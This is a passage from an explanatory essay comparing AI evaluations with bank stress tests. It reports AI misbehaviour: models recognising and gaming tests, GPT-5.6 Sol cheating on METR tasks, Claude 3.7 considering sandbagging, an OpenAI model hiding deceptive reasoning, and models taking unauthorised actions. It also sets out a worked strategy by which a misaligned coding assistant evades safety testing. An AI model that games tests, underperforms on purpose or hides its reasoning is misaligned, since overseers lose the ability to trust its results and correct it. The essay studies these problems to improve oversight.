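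The same researchers looked for signs that models had learned rules from hidden tests. On Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks, an AI judge found that Kimi-K3.1-Pro mentioned rules absent from its instructions in nine of 63 tasks, compared with one for the earlier Kimi-K3. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions for a task in musical harmony, it gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checked. Harder tasks can't explain this, although a model that has learned music theory might guess common vocal ranges. A separate problem is that a system may recognise that it is taking a test, even if it doesn't remember the answers.

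The 2019 finding therefore holds in a weaker form. Reusing a test does not usually change the ranking of language models much, and contamination often hasn't either where researchers could check. But some language models have clearly learned the test itself, which the older image systems could not easily do. A high rank on a public benchmark is therefore weaker evidence about a recent model than the older studies alone would suggest, unless its developer can show that it does equally well on new questions.

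One remedy is to keep the questions private and have a trusted third party run the test. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* describes this approach and then proposes publishing benchmarks in a form that models cannot learn from. Private questions prevent most contamination, but a developer could still submit 27 versions and announce only the best. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend that Chatbot Arena publish the result of every version submitted and limit each developer to a few private versions at a time, for example three.

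## AI systems that recognise a test, and which lessons from banking carry over

Private questions and a limit on the number of versions make it harder for a developer to tune a system to a test. But some AI systems recognise when they are being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*. Such a system could behave well in tests and differently in real use. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this, using software that detected emissions tests and temporarily switched to a low-emission mode. Bank loans differ from these systems because, although managers can rearrange them before a stress test, the loans themselves can't detect the test or respond to it.

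### What a pass proves when the system can respond

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses the Volkswagen case to explain the problem. The paper stresses that an AI system can defeat a test without consciousness or desires. Like the cars, it only has to behave as if it were reasoning strategically.

Their main example is an AI coding assistant. A company gives it 1,000 test tasks and releases it for 10,000 real ones only if it never writes insecure code in the tests. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is *misaligned*, here meaning that it acts to get insecure code into real use. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code at random in 1% of tasks, it would almost certainly fail the tests.

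A strategic assistant would instead choose the rate, *p*, that gets the most insecure code into use. If it can't tell tests from real tasks, it has to use the same rate in both:

*Expected insecure programs in use = (1 − p)^1,000 × 10,000 × p*

The first part is the chance of passing all 1,000 tests. The total is highest when *p* is about 0.1%, which gives the assistant a 37% chance of passing. If it passes, it writes about ten insecure programs in real use. An assistant that always recognises a test can behave well until its release.

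| Misaligned assistant | Chance that it passes | Chance that an assistant is misaligned if it passes | Insecure programs in use if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes insecure code at random in 1% of tasks | 0.004% | Less than 1 in 20,000 | 100 |
| Strategic, never recognises a test | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Strategic, always recognises a test | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |

In the last row, the company knows no more after the tests than it did before. Testing can still show that the assistant is able to write secure code, but not that it will do so.

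Even occasional recognition can defeat the tests. Suppose 1% of real tasks contain an unmistakable sign that they are real. The assistant's best strategy is to write secure code unless it sees that sign. It passes every test and then writes 100 insecure programs. Adding tests doesn't help, because the sign never appears in them. With 1,000 tests, waiting for the sign is the best strategy if it appears in at least about one real task in 1,000. With 10,000 tests, that threshold falls to one in 10,000, because the extra tests make it riskier to misbehave without the sign.

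Kovařík and colleagues warn against treating these simple models as descriptions of real systems. Whether the warning signs in those models matter today depends on how well current AI systems recognise tests and whether they then behave differently.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. They measured it from what the model wrote in its reasoning before answering, so the model may have recognised more tests or may only have mentioned being tested more often. The rise also doesn't show that the model behaved differently.

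Other experiments in the study did examine behaviour. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) report in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* that reasoning about being tested made models act covertly less often. Some of the apparent benefit of training against covert action may therefore have come from models recognising the tests.

As a hypothetical example, if a model acts covertly in 10% of tests when its reasoning doesn't mention a test and in 2% when it does, a rise in such mentions from 2% to 20.6% of tests lowers the overall rate of covert action from 9.8% to 8.4%. The model's behaviour in real use might not have changed. But this effect couldn't explain a fall from 10% to almost zero unless the model also recognised many tests without mentioning them.

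That is plausible, since models often don't write down what they recognise. Heidari and colleagues studied six models whose internal calculations researchers can inspect, and found in all six a signal that distinguished test questions from ordinary requests better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty test showed no sign that the model recognised the test, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers did show one. The signal may partly reflect differences in style or subject, because the ordinary requests came from real conversations and the test questions from benchmarks.

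A more direct approach is to ask a model whether a conversation came from a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) did this in *EvalDetectBench* with 12 models and 746 records of tests and real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

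These scores measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it thinks about tests unprompted. They are reliable only if the model answers honestly, and they depend on which model wrote the real conversations. All the models considered those with Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like. Even so, the improvement within each company's models suggests that recognition will become a larger problem.

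The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that adding or removing remarks about a test in a model's reasoning had at most small effects on its answers. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models had a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests. However, Heidari and colleagues cite research in which stated awareness of being tested made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests in a safety test.

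Anthropic also experimented on its own model, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being in a test, it cooperated somewhat more with harmful requests, with limited effects on other tests. The model might therefore be easier to misuse than its test results suggest. But suspecting a test may also help it spot misuse, in which case that suspicion would protect it in real use too.

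Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, investigated an incident in July 2026 in which models took unauthorised actions during its cybersecurity tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (UK AISI, 2026) found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 did not seem to act properly on evidence that it would harm real people outside the test. Some models also describe real use as a simulation. AISI therefore recommends that evaluators take bad behaviour in a test seriously even if the model's reasoning treats the situation as a simulation. That reasoning may be wrong, so a developer can't use it to excuse the behaviour.

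### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

A system can also distort a test by cheating. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, encountered this in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR usually measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says that METR used over 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

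METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or breaks a task's rules. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. In some attempts, the model obtained hidden information about how METR would judge its work. The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
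|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The figures differ so much because a model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate crosses 50%. Suppose a model tries ten tasks of the same length, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator leaves those attempts out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Tasks of that length could therefore be beyond the model's time horizon, exactly at it or well within it.

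Counting cheating as failure can understate what a model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success treats bypassing a task as evidence that the model can do it. Excluding cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

METR nevertheless concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of the best existing systems. It also did not think the model had reached the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based these judgements on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. They may well be right, but the independent test provided little of the evidence for them.

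Cheating doesn't prove that a model recognises a test, because it might take the same shortcuts in ordinary work. But METR also observed substantial reasoning about the test environment. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models were cheating more and learning to recognise when evaluators were testing them (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

### Banks and AI systems compared

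Some of these problems are familiar from banking, and others are new:

| | American bank stress tests | AI evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Who adapts | The bank's managers, between tests | The developer between tests, and possibly the system during one |
| What they know in advance | The models and draft scenarios | The questions in public benchmarks, and often the general format of private ones |
| What is fixed before the test appears | The balance sheet, under the timetable proposed in 2025 | The model, if the developer submits a final version, but not how it will behave |
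| What depends on the result | A capital requirement, through a formula | Publicity, and often release and safeguards under the developer's own policy |
| Who can inspect more than the score | Supervisors, with legal powers | The developer, and outsiders whom it lets in |

The comparison fails most clearly on the third line. Once the Federal Reserve has recorded a bank's balance sheet, a loan with given characteristics gets the same projected loss whether or not the bank has read the scenario. But an AI model can give one answer in a test and another in real use even if every number inside it stays the same, because its answer depends on the details of the request.

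The incentives also differ. A bank nearly always wants its projected fall in capital to be small. An AI developer wants a high score when it advertises a system's abilities, but may prefer a low one when the test measures a dangerous ability that would require stronger safeguards. Deliberate underperformance by a system is called *sandbagging*. Kovařík and colleagues give an example in which Claude 3.7 read that a high score in biology would prevent its release. It considered giving wrong answers, decided that the situation was probably a test of its ethics, and answered correctly. Evaluators of dangerous abilities therefore have to check whether a low score understates what the system can do, which is rarely a concern with banks.

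AI evaluators also have advantages over bank supervisors. *The Human Substitution Test as a Terminal Diagnosis for AI Evaluations* points out that evaluators can repeat a test many times and inspect a system's internal workings. They also don't have to wait years for a recession to check their predictions. If a system misbehaves in one in 1,000 ordinary tasks, a developer that monitors its use will soon see this. But monitoring is much less useful for behaviour that would occur only in a rare and dangerous situation, the AI equivalent of a severe recession.

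In a case study for Microsoft's *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, the legal scholar Kathryn Judge argues that the 2009 bank stress test could be rigorous because Congress had already provided $700bn, which the Treasury could use to recapitalise weak banks. Without such a backstop, regulators hesitate to reveal bad news that might start a panic. AI evaluators need a different backstop, such as an old system that the developer can keep selling while it fixes problems in the new one. Without that option, a developer that has promised customers a new system next week has a stronger incentive to explain away a bad result.

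### Keeping the test secret

The case for keeping tests secret is stronger in AI than in banking, because a published test can contaminate the training data of systems that take it later.

Descriptions of how evaluations work may have the same effect as leaked questions. Heidari and colleagues cite an experiment in which Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on invented documents about the design of evaluations. The models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks, though nothing they wrote suggested that they recognised a test. If real descriptions have a similar effect, an evaluator can spoil a safety test by explaining it in detail, even without releasing any questions.

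Secrecy is less useful once a system recognises that it is being tested. In Leitner and Williams's theory, secrecy restrains a bank because the bank can't be sure of passing. An AI system that recognises a safety test usually doesn't need to predict the pass mark, because the desired behaviour is obvious.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find. OpenAI was able to audit SWE-bench Verified and identify dozens of faulty tasks because the tasks were available. An essay on bank stress tests from the Systemic Risk Centre (2026), a research centre at the London School of Economics, favours more disclosure but warns that disclosure can go too far because of strategic behaviour. AI evaluators could sensibly publish what a test measures, how they score it and how every submitted version performed. They could keep current questions and the details that make a situation look real private,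 but let independent reviewers check both. They could publish the questions once they stop using them.

Banks have a legal argument for seeing their stress test because the result directly sets a binding requirement for them. AI developers mostly lack this argument, but they could make much the same one if a government made permission to release an AI system depend on a score. Evaluators would then find it harder to keep the test private.

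### Varying the test

Varying the scenarios exposes a bank that has prepared for only one kind of recession, and new questions similarly expose an AI system that has memorised old ones. But new questions that still look like tests don't expose a system that recognises tests in general. Li and colleagues combined the judgements of three leading models on a selection of benchmarks and found an average score above 0.83, where 1 means that the models identified a test on every question they were asked.

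Realism therefore matters more than variety. AISI tried to make its tests look like real use of a coding assistant. Four models, including GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, then did little better than chance at telling ordinary test tasks from real ones (UK AISI, 2026). But when AISI asked, both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 could distinguish real use from tests of whether a model would sabotage safety research. Sabotage tests may be harder to disguise because they need an unusual opportunity to do harm, which itself looks suspicious.

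More capable AI can help evaluators build realistic tests, but it will also be better at spotting artificial ones, so it is unclear whether evaluators can keep up. Kovařík and colleagues think research on which ability improves faster could show whether useful tests will remain possible. In the meantime, evaluators can follow Li and colleagues' advice and report how recognisable a test is alongside its results, since a good safety score means more when the system can't distinguish the test from real use.

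The second Systemic Risk Centre (2026) essay gives another reason to vary bank stress tests. It argues that the tests have become so predictable and reassuring that they risk serving as implicit certification. It recommends more exploratory work, including *reverse stress tests*, which start from a failure and look for events that could cause it. An AI evaluator could likewise start from a harmful action and search for situations in which a system takes it. Finding such a situation would be useful evidence even if the system suspected a test, but failing to find one would prove little.

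### Fixing the system before the test

A developer can't tune its system to the test questions if it must submit the final version before the evaluator chooses them. If it may submit only one version, it also can't report the luckiest of many attempts. Such rules are easier to enforce for AI developers than for banks, because a bank's balance sheet changes every day, while an evaluator can keep an exact copy of an AI model and later check that the developer released the same one.

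The evaluator also has to hold the instructions and the prompts in the surrounding software constant, along with the model. METR believes that their wording can affect how often a model cheats. If a developer changes them after the test, the result may not apply to the product that customers use. METR's access to both the final GPT-5.6 Sol and a version without some of its safeguards was also useful, because testing both can help separate what the model is able to do from how well those safeguards work.

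Freezing the system before a test stops developers from adapting it to the test, but the system can still recognise that it is being tested. The strategic coding assistant in the earlier example passes 1,000 tests without changing. Freezing the system is still worthwhile because otherwise an evaluator can't tell whether a surprising result came from the system's behaviour or from a late change by the developer.

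### Examiners inside the company

If a system can behave well whenever it recognises a test, evaluators need evidence from outside the test. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was obvious and that OpenAI had found and reported it. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because training could have taught the model to avoid detection. METR says an ordinary evaluation before release can't rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

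In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to accept embedded outside evaluators. Banking offers some support for the idea. In Europe, supervisors' questions during the 2016 stress test may have led banks to reduce their risk. But access isn't enough. Supervisors knew about some of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses but did not get them fixed before it failed.

The terms of access matter too. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval of its report. METR says the review was meant only to protect confidential information and didn't change its conclusions. However, OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat its work as formal oversight. In Britain, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public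 when a developer refuses to give AISI access before release. A useful pledge would let embedded evaluators publish their conclusions without the company's approval and disclose when the company has denied them access.

Examiners also have to decide what to look at, because nobody can read through all the calculations in a large AI model. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, study a similar problem, in which a regulator sees only a simplified description of a lender's complex credit-scoring model. They find that the best description usually focuses on where the lender's interests differ from the regulator's, rather than capturing as much as possible about the model's average behaviour.

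They tested this with American credit records. Without regulation, the lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. A rule based on a general description of the model cut the gap to 0.9 points, and one based on a targeted description cut it almost to zero. Forcing the lender to use a simple, fully transparent model reduced the gap by only 1.0 point and made its predictions considerably worse.

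This suggests that an embedded AI examiner should concentrate on the questions where a developer gains most from a lenient answer, such as how to treat cheating or which incidents to investigate. The evidence is only suggestive for AI systems that recognise tests, because a credit-scoring model doesn't respond to an audit. Kovařík and colleagues caution that inspecting a system's internal workings could eventually fail in the same way as observing its behaviour, although those workings may be harder to disguise.

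### Separating measurement from reward

A reform like Barr's plan to separate stress tests from capital requirements could remove two rewards for scoring well on AI evaluations. The first is the developer's reward of sales or permission to release. The second is part of training, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a good score.

There is a strong case for not training a system on the tests used to measure it. If a developer trains a system on a test for misconduct, the system may learn either to avoid misconduct or to avoid detection, and the developer can no longer tell which from the test. Kovařík and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that was penalised in training for signs of deception in its written reasoning. It learned to hide those signs and kept misbehaving. METR praised OpenAI for not training GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning this way. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* also urges policymakers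 to ensure that models' reasoning stays readable. A developer can apply the same principle to its tests by using some for training and keeping others only for measurement.

Removing the developer's reward for cheating is harder, because a test that can never delay a release gives the developer little reason to cheat but also offers little protection. The Federal Reserve faced the same trade-off with its exploratory scenarios.

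A partial solution is to require basic safeguards whatever a system's score. IAPS recommends stronger safeguards after release, which could include monitoring and limits on what a system can do without human approval. Evaluators could still demand more protection after a bad result, but a good result wouldn't remove the basic safeguards. A system that had fooled its evaluators would therefore still face some constraints in real use. Developers would have to pay for these safeguards even on systems that don't need them, which is the same disadvantage as with Barr's fixed capital buffer.
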